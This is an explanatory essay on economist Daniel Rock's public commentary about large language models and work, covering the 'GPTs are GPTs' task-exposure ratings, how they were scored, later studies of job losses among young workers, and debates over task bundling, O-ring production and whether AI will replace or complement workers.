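# Daniel Rock's public commentary on generative AI, jobs and the pace of change

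## Who Daniel Rock is and the study behind his commentary

Daniel Rock is an economist at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes work. He is best known for *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which he wrote with Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin, all three then affiliated with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The study estimated how much of the work in US jobs could be done faster with large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or code in reply to a request.

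Some readers took the study's figures as a forecast of how many jobs AI would destroy, and Rock has spent much of the time since explaining in talks and podcasts why he thinks that reading is wrong. He believes that AI will change a great deal of work, that whether workers gain from the change will depend on labour markets, and that companies need years of investment before most of the benefits arrive. These arguments rely heavily on the study's definitions.

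### Career and company

Rock studied at Wharton as an undergraduate, worked as an algorithmic trader at DRW Trading, and then earned his master's degree and doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the Wharton School's *Daniel Rock* page. He is now an assistant professor of operations, information and decisions. His doctoral adviser was Erik Brynjolfsson, who ran MIT's research group on the digital economy.

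Rock traces his interest in AI to a seminar in 2013, his first year at MIT. He told Benzell and Fradkin, the economists who host the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, that the MIT researcher John Leonard said at the seminar that true self-driving cars were decades away. Other specialists were promising them in five to ten years. Rock thought that such a wide disagreement among experts gave an economist something to work on.

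Rock first worked on a scoring system for an older kind of AI. In 2018 he, Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell rated 18,156 work tasks for their "suitability for machine learning". They concluded that machine learning could fully automate few occupations, and that companies would usually have to redesign jobs to get much out of it. These two main themes of his commentary therefore predate ChatGPT. A third comes from a 2021 paper with Brynjolfsson and Chad Syverson on the "productivity J-curve", the tendency of official statistics to understate productivity while firms build up the know-how a new technology needs, and to overstate it later.

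Rock also has a commercial interest in the subject. With Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and James Milin, he founded Workhelix, which advises companies on where to use AI. AI Fund's *Workhelix* page lists him as its director of research. The company splits a client's jobs into tasks and scores how well each one suits AI, according to MIT News, citing TechCrunch. This is close to the study's method. Rock therefore stands to gain when companies believe that AI will benefit those that plan its use carefully, which is roughly what he argues in public.

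### How the study rated tasks

The study's unit of analysis is the task, a single activity within a job, such as writing an email. Eloundou and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database. The version they used listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. O\*NET also groups tasks under 2,087 broader activities that different occupations share, but these groupings can be misleading. For example, online merchants and casino cage cashiers both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the merchant sends a confirmation email while the cashier cashes a cheque across a counter.

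For every task the study asked whether an LLM, alone or with added software, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task that passes is "exposed". Raters were to imagine a worker of average skill, and quality counted as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The authors call the threshold of one half "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could grasp it easily, and because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. Each task got one of these ratings:

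- E0, not exposed. Repairing factory equipment is an example, as is any task that requires a lot of contact in person.
- E1, exposed to an LLM alone. Translating a text, editing a document and writing code to instructions all belong here.
- E2, exposed only once somebody builds further software on top of the LLM, such as a tool that searches a company's own records or suggests live replies to a customer service agent. Tasks that need image tools had a separate label at first, which the authors then folded into E2.

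The sample ratings that the authors gave as guidance put an allergist's task of prescribing medication under E2, but noted that a human must still make the final decision. Exposure therefore covers both automation, in which AI does a task without a person, and augmentation, in which AI helps a person do the task better or faster. The ratings do not separate the two. They also don't show whether anyone will want to use AI for the task. In an interview for the *Community Perspective* series of AI2050, a research programme that made him a fellow in 2023, Rock described this kind of scoring as a measure of "technological feasibility, not what's economically or socially viable".

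This produced two sets of ratings. The first came from people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and from the authors, who rated the plainly physical activities. These raters knew the models well but knew very little about most of the jobs. In *Labor Market Impact Potential of Large Language Models*, a talk to technology managers, Rock (2023) said he had looked into having doctors rate the medical tasks and found that it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The second set came from an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The authors had adjusted its instructions until its answers agreed better with a sample of the human ones, so its ratings are not a fully independent check.

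Humans and GPT-4 agreed fairly well on which tasks were exposed to the technology at all, but much less on which ones a plain chatbot could already speed up (E1). Their ratings matched 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that rating to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who picked 15% of tasks at random would match about three-quarters of the time. The correlation between them was just 0.22. When E1 and E2 are counted together as exposed, the ratings matched 82.1% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation rose to 0.65.

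### From ratings to scores

To turn ratings into a score for a whole job, the study combines them in three ways, which it labels with Greek letters. Alpha (α) is the share of tasks rated E1. Beta (β) adds half the share rated E2, and zeta (ζ) adds all of it. Take a job with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0:

α = 0.2

β = 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4

ζ = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6

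The same job is therefore one-fifth or three-fifths exposed, depending on how much weight one gives to software that may not exist yet. The half weight in β stands for the extra investment such software would need, but the value of one half is a convention that isn't derived from the data. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that he likes β, the middle measure, more than his co-authors do.

The scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. O\*NET marks some tasks as "core" to an occupation and others as "supplemental", and in several of the study's results core tasks count double. If the two E1 tasks in the example were the job's only core tasks, α would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. Even this weighting is only a crude measure of which tasks matter most in a job, and the authors admit that it yields some curious results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

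Across all the tasks in the database, the averages were as follows.

| Measure | What it counts | Ten-task example | All tasks, human ratings | All tasks, GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| β | E1 plus half of E2 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ζ | E1 plus E2 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

An LLM alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks, and an LLM with further software could do so for between 47% and 56%. In the study's other well-known figures, about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use β, and the 19% is especially sensitive to that choice. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but up to 49% have at least half exposed if E2 tasks count in full.

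Rock quotes these numbers from memory in interviews, and they vary slightly. He gave the larger share of tasks as 46% in the 2023 talk and on *Justified Posteriors*, and as "54% or something" on Feedforward's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a podcast episode for members of a group that counts him among its experts. Both are close to the study's averages by occupation, which put ζ at 46% on the human ratings and 55% on GPT-4's. A different 46%, which is a share of jobs rather than tasks, causes more confusion. When *Science* published *GPTs are GPTs* in June 2024, the summary stated that just over 46% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected when added software is included, compared with 1.8% with LLMs alone.

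All of these estimates date from 2023. The instructions to raters described a system that worked only with text, handled about 2,000 words of context and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Rock has said that the raters also considered models they could reasonably foresee. But chatbots now read long documents and search the web without any extra tool, so some tasks rated E2 in 2023 would presumably be E1 today. In 2025 Rock thought somebody should probably redo the ratings because of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, though he did not much want to do it himself.

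In April 2026, he said on the Feedforward podcast that the numbers were "holding up pretty well", because some of the work that had needed extra software was becoming possible. He also said that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer by themselves, were starting to reach tasks he had kept as examples of where AI might not help. The second remark is slightly at odds with the first, because if agents can now do work that the raters would have marked E0, then ζ, which the study offered as an upper bound, is too low for current systems.

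### Why the title has two kinds of GPT

The "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model OpenAI builds. Economists had long used the same letters for a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electric power. The title claims that the first is a case of the second. (Rock joked in his 2023 talk that most of the work had gone into getting the title to come out.)

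A general-purpose technology has to be pervasive, improve over time, and lead to further inventions that make it more useful. Eloundou and colleagues used the task ratings to test the first and third conditions. For pervasiveness, they looked at how widely exposure spreads and found at least some in most occupations. For further inventions, they compared α with ζ. Adding software raises the share of exposed tasks by 32 percentage points on the human ratings and by 42 on GPT-4's. Both increases are more than twice the share exposed to an LLM alone. For improvement over time, they relied on earlier research; Rock says they "punt" on that condition because the answer was obvious.

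The evidence on further inventions is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Raters were to mark a task E2 if it was "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time it took, so the gap between α and ζ measures what people who knew the models well expected others to build. The study did not systematically examine who was using LLMs. Later work has, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in use between occupations and tasks.

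Rock takes the label "general-purpose technology" as a reason for caution, because such technologies have been very hard to forecast in their early years. He compares asking what generative AI will do to the workforce in the long run with asking James Watt what steam would do to the world economy when his engines were still pumping water out of coal mines. On this reading, the study counts equally against confident predictions of mass unemployment and confident predictions that little will change.

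### Where Rock has made his case

Rock's outlook shifted between 2024 and 2026, so it matters when he said what. His main appearances are these:

- 2023: the talk *Labor Market Impact Potential of Large Language Models*, for IT Revolution, which runs conferences for technology managers.
- 9 and 10 September 2024: a podcast and then an article on LLMs and jobs for Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.
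- 11 February 2025: a second podcast for Knowledge at Wharton, on AI, productivity and innovation.
- 2025: the long interview with Benzell and Fradkin on *Justified Posteriors*.
- 28 April 2026: Faster, Please!'s *The future of work in an age of AI* (2026), a podcast interview on forecasting, exposure and growth.
- 30 April 2026: the Feedforward episode, in which the journalist Adam Davidson asked him how his views had changed over the past year.

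## Which workers are exposed, and why exposure is not a job-loss forecast

### Who has the most exposed jobs

LLMs mostly affect people who work with text, data and code. In a September 2024 Knowledge at Wharton article, Rock named lawyers, analysts, scientists and technologists as especially likely to feel the effects. The examples he gave AI2050 were lawyers, programmers, salespeople and marketers. Interpreters, poets and proofreaders also score near the top for exposure, while cooks, carpenters and motorcycle mechanics have little or none. Mathematicians scored so high that some sent angry emails to Rock's co-author Pamela Mishkin.

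Rock was surprised that better-paid workers came out as more exposed, because people had generally expected automation to reach lower-paid work, such as clerical jobs, first. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues compared exposure measures from several studies and also found that they converge on high-wage occupations. They report that in high-income countries 8.5% of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9% of men's.

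The old expectation about clerical work was partly right, however. Rock and his co-authors also tried a narrower rating of whether an LLM could do a task with no person involved. Clerical work and routine information processing scored highest on it, and Rock told AI2050 that the results looked much like the last wave of ordinary software automation. A lawyer may therefore have more tasks than a clerk that an LLM could speed up, but fewer that it could do alone.

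Rock expects the effects to differ even among people whose work an LLM can speed up. He told Knowledge at Wharton that LLMs help entrepreneurs who were already skilled, which would widen the gap between strong and weak performers. In call centres, however, the gap narrows because new employees who use an LLM catch up very quickly with their most talented colleagues. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. They add that some of the novices' gains in controlled experiments may come from pasting in the AI's answer unchanged rather than from learning the job.

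### What the scores cannot predict

Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that some readers had taken his study to mean "If you're exposed, you're hosed," but he had seen no data to support that. He called the two "possibly orthogonal", meaning they may be unrelated. He and his co-authors did not design the exposure scores to predict wages or employment. Rock, who used to work in finance, thinks of exposure as a measure of risk, in the sense that a risky investment can go up or down.

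Rock says exposure scores don't forecast job losses partly because they describe the technology and leave out the market for the work, including how much more of it customers would buy if it became cheaper. He also argues that people may choose not to use AI for a task even when it works, and gives radiology as an example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that demand for radiologists would drop. Rock accepts that an image-reading model could probably detect a broken bone, but says radiologists also interpret difficult cases and somebody has to tell patients what is wrong. He thinks it would be terrible bedside manner to have an LLM deliver the diagnosis.

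The radiologist example combines two points. A task-by-task score can already account for the many things radiologists do besides reading routine scans, but it can't capture whether patients, hospitals and courts will accept AI in a role it could technically fill. Rock's caution depends on that acceptance, which may change as people get used to the technology.

Rock also argues that the official task lists miss much of what workers do. He told AI2050 that if people did precisely what their job required, "everything breaks". An airline agent, for example, may notice that a passenger is about to lose his temper and upgrade him before he becomes a bigger problem. Rock doubts that machines will take over this kind of judgement soon. That is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, so it is less secure than his other reasons for caution, most of which would hold however capable the models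 became.

In the September 2024 article, Rock said that job losses should not be "our operating model", that much of the talk about LLMs had been alarmist, and that knowledge workers should find the technology exciting. But he added that economists should watch for places where losses might occur. The exposure scores support his optimistic forecast no better than a pessimistic one.

### What Rock thinks the scores are good for

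Rock's favourite use of the scores is to test whether LLMs are a general-purpose technology, the subject of the study's title. He also thinks they show where people will start to use LLMs. Benzell suggested that an OpenAI salesman could use the scores to decide which potential customers to approach, and Rock more or less agreed. He said he had not known when he wrote the paper that the scores would work this way.

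As a check, Rock cites the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, matches users' conversations to the tasks in O\*NET. He says that actual use lined up reasonably well with the scores, except that the index showed less use for managerial tasks than he would have expected. This puzzled him because he uses LLMs for management all the time at his own company. Benzell guessed that managerial use was low because many people use Claude for hobbies, and people don't manage as a hobby.

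Data from one company's users is a rough check on the exposure scores. It also covers only where people use LLMs, which is much easier to predict than what happens to their jobs. Bick and colleagues compared exposure with use and found that the scores fall far short of fully predicting even use.

### How the scores enter growth forecasts

Economists have also put the ratings into models of the whole economy, and the results depend heavily on which rating they use. Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the narrow automation rating in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and estimated about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Rock said the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the broader exposure scores and estimated roughly 0.7 points a year.

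The choice of rating matters so much because it determines how much work counts as affected by AI. In a simple model, the productivity gain is roughly that share of work multiplied by the average saving on it. If AI cuts costs by a quarter wherever people use it, the gain is 1% when it affects 4% of the economy's work and 10% when it affects 40%. A narrow rating therefore lowers the forecast, though the two forecasts may well differ in other assumptions too.

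Rock objects that Acemoglu's input does not measure exposure. As he describes it, the rating uses a five-point scale, and only the top levels, which cover a small proportion of tasks, count as automation. He is not surprised that a small input led to a small result, and he also says he doesn't "love those scores." The narrow rating leaves out, for example, the time a lawyer saves by having an LLM draft a contract and then checking it.

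This is a fair objection to treating 0.07 points as the whole effect of AI, but it doesn't show that 0.7 is right. The broad scores count tasks that an LLM could speed up, including many that first require someone to build more software. A growth forecast also depends on how many companies will build it and when. Rock seems relaxed about this. He calls the scores a public good, admits they are noisy, and wishes modellers had something more useful.

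### Rival indices and ageing ratings

Other researchers have built exposure scores of their own, and these often disagree. Benzell mentioned a paper by Morgan Frank that compares about ten of them, and said they were "all completely different". (The paper's title is *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, which is just what Rock says his scores are not for, but the hosts did not press him on that.)

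Rock replied that the indices measure different things. His own 2018 score for machine learning, for example, differs greatly from the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose 2013 study is probably the best known of its kind, asked which whole jobs computers could take over. According to Rock, they started from computer science professors' educated guesses about a sample of jobs.

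That explains some of the disagreement, but it also means that "AI exposure" has no single definition, so a forecaster can get a different answer by picking a different index. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the indices converge, but this doesn't mean they agree about particular jobs. Two indices can both put well-paid occupations near the top and still rank accountants and architects in opposite orders.

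The ratings also go out of date, which Rock calls an important weakness of the method. He thought a new round was probably needed because of reasoning models. Old ratings are less of a problem for studies that only rank occupations from most to least exposed, since the order can stay the same even if every score is too low. But the order would change if newer systems mainly improved at work that the 2023 raters had marked as out of reach.

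### Job losses among young workers

The strongest challenge to Rock's position comes from economists who use exposure scores for the purpose he warns against. They group occupations by exposure and check whether employment in the groups diverged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) applied exposure scores to records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, mainly using GPT-4's version of β, the middle score that Rock prefers. Brynjolfsson is Rock's former adviser and business partner, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the scores.

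They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, and it grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

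The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly diverged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic index to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them from those where they mostly work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no similar decline in the second. They suggest that LLMs are better at replacing knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than what people learn from experience.

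Critics have offered other explanations. Responding to an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) in EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* blamed the sharp rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing more and less exposed occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table gives their estimates, for firms with records going back to 2018, of how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

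| What the comparison holds constant | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All of these together | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the researchers acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Accounting for education halves the gap, and with everything held constant it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates' jobs may have been suffering for an unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI harms those jobs by replacing what people learn at university, holding education constant hides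 part of its effect. The researchers think the truth could lie anywhere between these two explanations.

Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations boomed relative to others early in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT's release. The authors report that their relative position rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, so about 17 points of the fall go beyond a return to the old level. If the fall were only a reversal of the boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, when the gap was back to its old level, but it continued for more than three years. It also persists when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, and with five other exposure measures, including the 2018 score that Rock worked on.

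The size of the gap is less certain outside ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, the corresponding gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data, and it could have been zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and part of the difference elsewhere may come from changes in how the bureau weights the survey. The authors describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

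### Weaker results from other countries

The pattern in France is similar to the American one but milder, and in both countries the change appears in who gets hired before it appears in total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

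Canada's figures fit the theory less well. Statistics Canada looked at labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people leave jobs. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds in jobs with low exposure fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI was more likely to replace workers, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main cause of the decline, the rate should have fallen more in those jobs.

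Hiring for coding-intensive jobs did drop more steeply in Canada, from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, noted that the rate had gone above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. He also mentioned US tariffs and large swings in immigration, which make any effect of AI hard to isolate. The Canadian age group is much wider than the American one and includes teenagers, which could hide losses among recent graduates. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume the American result holds elsewhere. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also cite Danish research that found effects smaller than 1%.

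### Whether the losses contradict Rock

These studies are largely consistent with Rock's claim that an exposure score by itself does not forecast employment. In the American data, high exposure alone indicated little about an occupation's total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the losses when they also considered workers' ages, and then how people used AI. Even for 22- to 25-year-olds, employment rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations, compared with about 60% of the least exposed. Exposure may therefore be a measure of risk, with some highly exposed occupations doing well but more of them doing badly.

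Rock's stronger suggestion, that exposure and harm may be unrelated, looks doubtful for Americans in their early twenties. He said in 2025 that he had seen no data showing that exposed workers were worse off, but by August 2026 a large payroll study had found that one group of them was. That correlation counts against his suggestion, although the study doesn't establish that AI is to blame and the education result leaves plenty of room for other causes.

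The losses also complicate his call-centre example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report falling employment of young workers in several occupations, including customer support, where Rock says new call-centre staff catch up fastest with the help of an LLM. The technology may be very good for the beginners who get hired, even as employers hire fewer of them.

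## What decides whether AI helps or replaces workers

Rock thinks that whether AI augments workers or automates their tasks is a poor guide to whether they should be pleased, although many people hope for augmentation.

### Why the label doesn't settle it

Rock gave Benzell and Fradkin four cases:

- AI automates a task the worker hates. The worker is thrilled and spends the time on something else.
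- AI automates the worker's whole job. The worker has to find another one.
- AI augments a worker, who becomes more productive and earns more.
- AI augments a worker so much that one person does the work of ten, and the company fires the other nine.

Automation and augmentation can therefore each turn out well or badly. In February 2025, Rock told Knowledge at Wharton that the debate over the two matters "at some unit of analysis", but not for a manager deciding where to use the technology. He accepts that the distinction is elegant in models of the whole economy, but objects to basing policy on it task by task.

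The four cases show that the label doesn't determine the outcome, but they don't show how often each outcome occurs. Automation could still be worse for workers on average, and the American payroll data provide some evidence that it is for young people.

### How demand changes the result

Rock thinks the market for the work matters more. He told Knowledge at Wharton in September 2024 that LLMs would affect customer service and financial analysis very differently. Higher productivity would expand demand in some fields, but in others there might not be enough extra work for everyone.

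Rock didn't put numbers on this, but an invented example shows how much can depend on demand. Suppose that twenty analysts write reports, and AI lets each of them write twice as many at no extra cost. Competition then halves the price of a report. How many more reports customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e. Each analyst now writes twice as many reports, so:

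analysts needed = 20 × 2^e ÷ 2 = 20 × 2^(e−1)

| Elasticity (*e*) | Reports sold, compared with before | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | about 14 |
| 1 | 2 times | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | about 28 |

The tool augments the analysts in every row, but six lose their jobs in the first row and the company hires eight more in the last. If the company has no competitors and keeps the old price, sales don't grow and it needs only ten analysts.

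Demand matters even more when the tool is more powerful. If each analyst could do the work of twenty and the price fell to a twentieth, the company would need four or five analysts at a demand elasticity of 0.5 and about 89 at 1.5.

The example covers only the number of jobs, but pay can move in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, explains in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the result depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. If automation removes the easy part of a job, fewer people can do what is left, so they can charge more. If it removes the expert part, more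 people qualify and pay falls.

### Weak and strong bundles

When Rock was a graduate student, he sat next to the economist Joseph Stiglitz at a lunch, and Stiglitz asked him why jobs exist, that is, why employers bundle certain tasks together. In 2025 Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that he still had no great answer beyond a vague one about the cost of coordinating people. By April 2026 he had found a better one. He told Feedforward that two recent papers had changed his thinking, though not enough for him to throw out his old framework.

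The first paper, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* by Garicano, Li and Wu, is about which tasks an employer can split off from a job. They point out that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". A company hires a lawyer to do a whole job, so AI's effect on that job depends on the cost of separating the tasks AI can do from the rest. They model a job with two tasks. If the bundle is weak, the employer can give one task to AI and keep a narrower job for the person. If it is strong, separating the tasks costs too much, so the person keeps both and does the job better with AI's help.

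Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* lists what makes a bundle of tasks strong: one person may have to accept liability for all of them, doing one may make the worker better at another, or they may all require the same background knowledge. Radiology seems to fit, since radiologists also check the patient's history, decide how urgent a case is and sign the report. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, but ten years after Hinton's prediction demand for radiologists has risen and they are in short supply. The ageing population accounts for some of this demand, so radiology is not a clean test of the theory.

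AI can also change the bundles themselves. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites work by Gans showing that employers may regroup tasks even if AI fully automates none of them, because it changes the cost of passing context from one person to another. Rock's example of a new bundle is the "forward-deployed engineer", who works at a customer's site and needs both engineering and social skills. His own company has one. (Benzell asked whether this wasn't just a consultant.)

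In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans finds that a strong bundle can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a senior lawyer who must understand every detail of a case may keep her job and use AI for the research she once gave to a junior. If this is common, bundling could protect experienced workers but leave fewer openings for graduates.

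### O-ring jobs

The second paper, *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), is about tasks that depend on one another. It is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the idea in 1993 to describe production in which one bad component can ruin everything else, and Gans and Goldfarb apply it to the tasks within a job. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives some good examples, such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

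Rock contrasts this with *GPTs are GPTs*, which he says treats every task in a job as equally important. Some of the paper's results give core tasks double weight, but its scores still add the tasks up. He also describes O-ring output as the minimum of the inputs. Kremer's original model multiplies them, as The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains* notes.

To see the difference, suppose an analyst has two tasks, building financial models and explaining them to clients, each scored for quality from 0 to 1. She scores 0.5 for modelling and 0.8 for explaining. AI then takes over the modelling and does it perfectly. The last two columns of the table show how much output would rise if her score for explaining improved from 0.8 to 0.9.

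| How the tasks combine | Output before AI | Output with AI | Value of better explaining before AI | Value of better explaining with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted average | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product (Kremer) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Minimum (Rock's description) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |

AI doubles the value of the analyst's remaining skill if the tasks are multiplied, but has no effect on it if they are added together. Rock's version overstates how strict Kremer's model is by making better explaining worthless until AI has fixed the modelling. But in both versions AI makes the remaining human task more valuable, which is the point Rock takes from the paper.

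Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others and do them better. They conclude that automating one task changes how worthwhile it is to automate the rest, and that companies may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even if the technology improves smoothly. They also conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates only part of the job. They argue that exposure scores that add up tasks will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. Rock seems happy to accept this criticism of how people use scores like his.

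In 2025, before the paper came out, Rock predicted that people would spend most of their time on whatever they were least productive at. On the Feedforward podcast, Davidson quoted the programmer Kent Beck, who said that 90% of his work had become a commodity but the other 10% was worth far more than ten times as much as before. Rock said this was exactly an O-ring model.

The theory is reassuring only while some important task needs a person. Even then, an employer may need fewer people. If each analyst produces twice as much, the number of jobs depends on demand for their work.

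Rock told Feedforward that companies would probably spend the next two to three years working out which parts of each job matter. He expects this to be "kind of painful" for office workers, whose individual output has always been hard to measure. He went through this himself as a trader, when his firm, which had judged the trading system as a whole, decided to calculate the profit and loss on the trades he made by hand. Some of those trades lost money because their purpose was to reduce risk, and he had to ask his boss how much risk the firm wanted.

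### The case for expecting mass replacement

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more pessimistic than Rock. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Amodei's forecasts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work.

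This is a serious argument. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others that the machines couldn't do. If AI can learn those other tasks too, workers would have no obvious tasks to move to. The bottlenecks that make workers valuable in the O-ring model would disappear one by one, and companies would give any new tasks to AI as well.

Amodei has wavered. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. This is close to Gans and Goldfarb's argument. A month later he said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

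Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as of July 2026. Unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen any faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory also reported that there was no job in O\*NET for which Claude handled every task. These findings are good reasons to doubt that AI is already a general substitute for labour. But they don't refute Amodei's five-year forecast, because it runs until 2030 and his argument is about what AI will become.

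Rock disagrees mainly because he thinks human wants are unlimited. When Davidson suggested that the economy might not need many people, Rock said no, because there would always be ways to make things better for somebody. But unlimited wants guarantee only demand for goods and services, which creates jobs only if people do some of the work better or more cheaply than machines. Rock's argument therefore also depends on his claim that people have a lasting advantage in noticing problems and adjusting how a system works. That advantage would have to disappear for Amodei's forecast to come true.

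### The case for steering AI

Other economists think society should influence the kind of AI that companies build. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announces a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. In it, Brynjolfsson says we must "guide AI to complement humans rather than simply imitate them". Acemoglu calls for redirecting AI so that it benefits workers. David Autor, who runs the MIT Stone Center with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also signed the statement.

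Supporters of this view can point out that technology complements work as well as automating it, as Autor said in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* Developers decide which to aim for, and they may not have the right incentives. A company can charge a lot for software that saves an employer twenty salaries, but it doesn't bear the losses of the twenty people who lose their jobs. So it may build too many tools that replace workers and too few that make their skills more valuable.

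Rock agrees that the outcome is a choice. He told Knowledge at Wharton that companies, managers and workers could choose how to use AI, and that he trusted them to choose well. He leaves the decision to the people who use the technology, while the statement's signatories also want public institutions to shape what gets built. Rock's trust seems optimistic in his own fourth case, where the manager who decides also gains from firing nine people.

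But his argument is a serious problem for any policy that tries to steer AI by how tools are labelled. A government that subsidised "augmenting" tools might subsidise the one that lets a single analyst replace nineteen others. To avoid this, it would need to know how demand would respond and which tasks required expertise. Autor and Thompson's example of two kinds of clerk supports both sides. The effects of automation follow a pattern, so steering may be possible, but someone who knew only that computers were automating routine tasks could not have predicted which clerks' pay would rise.

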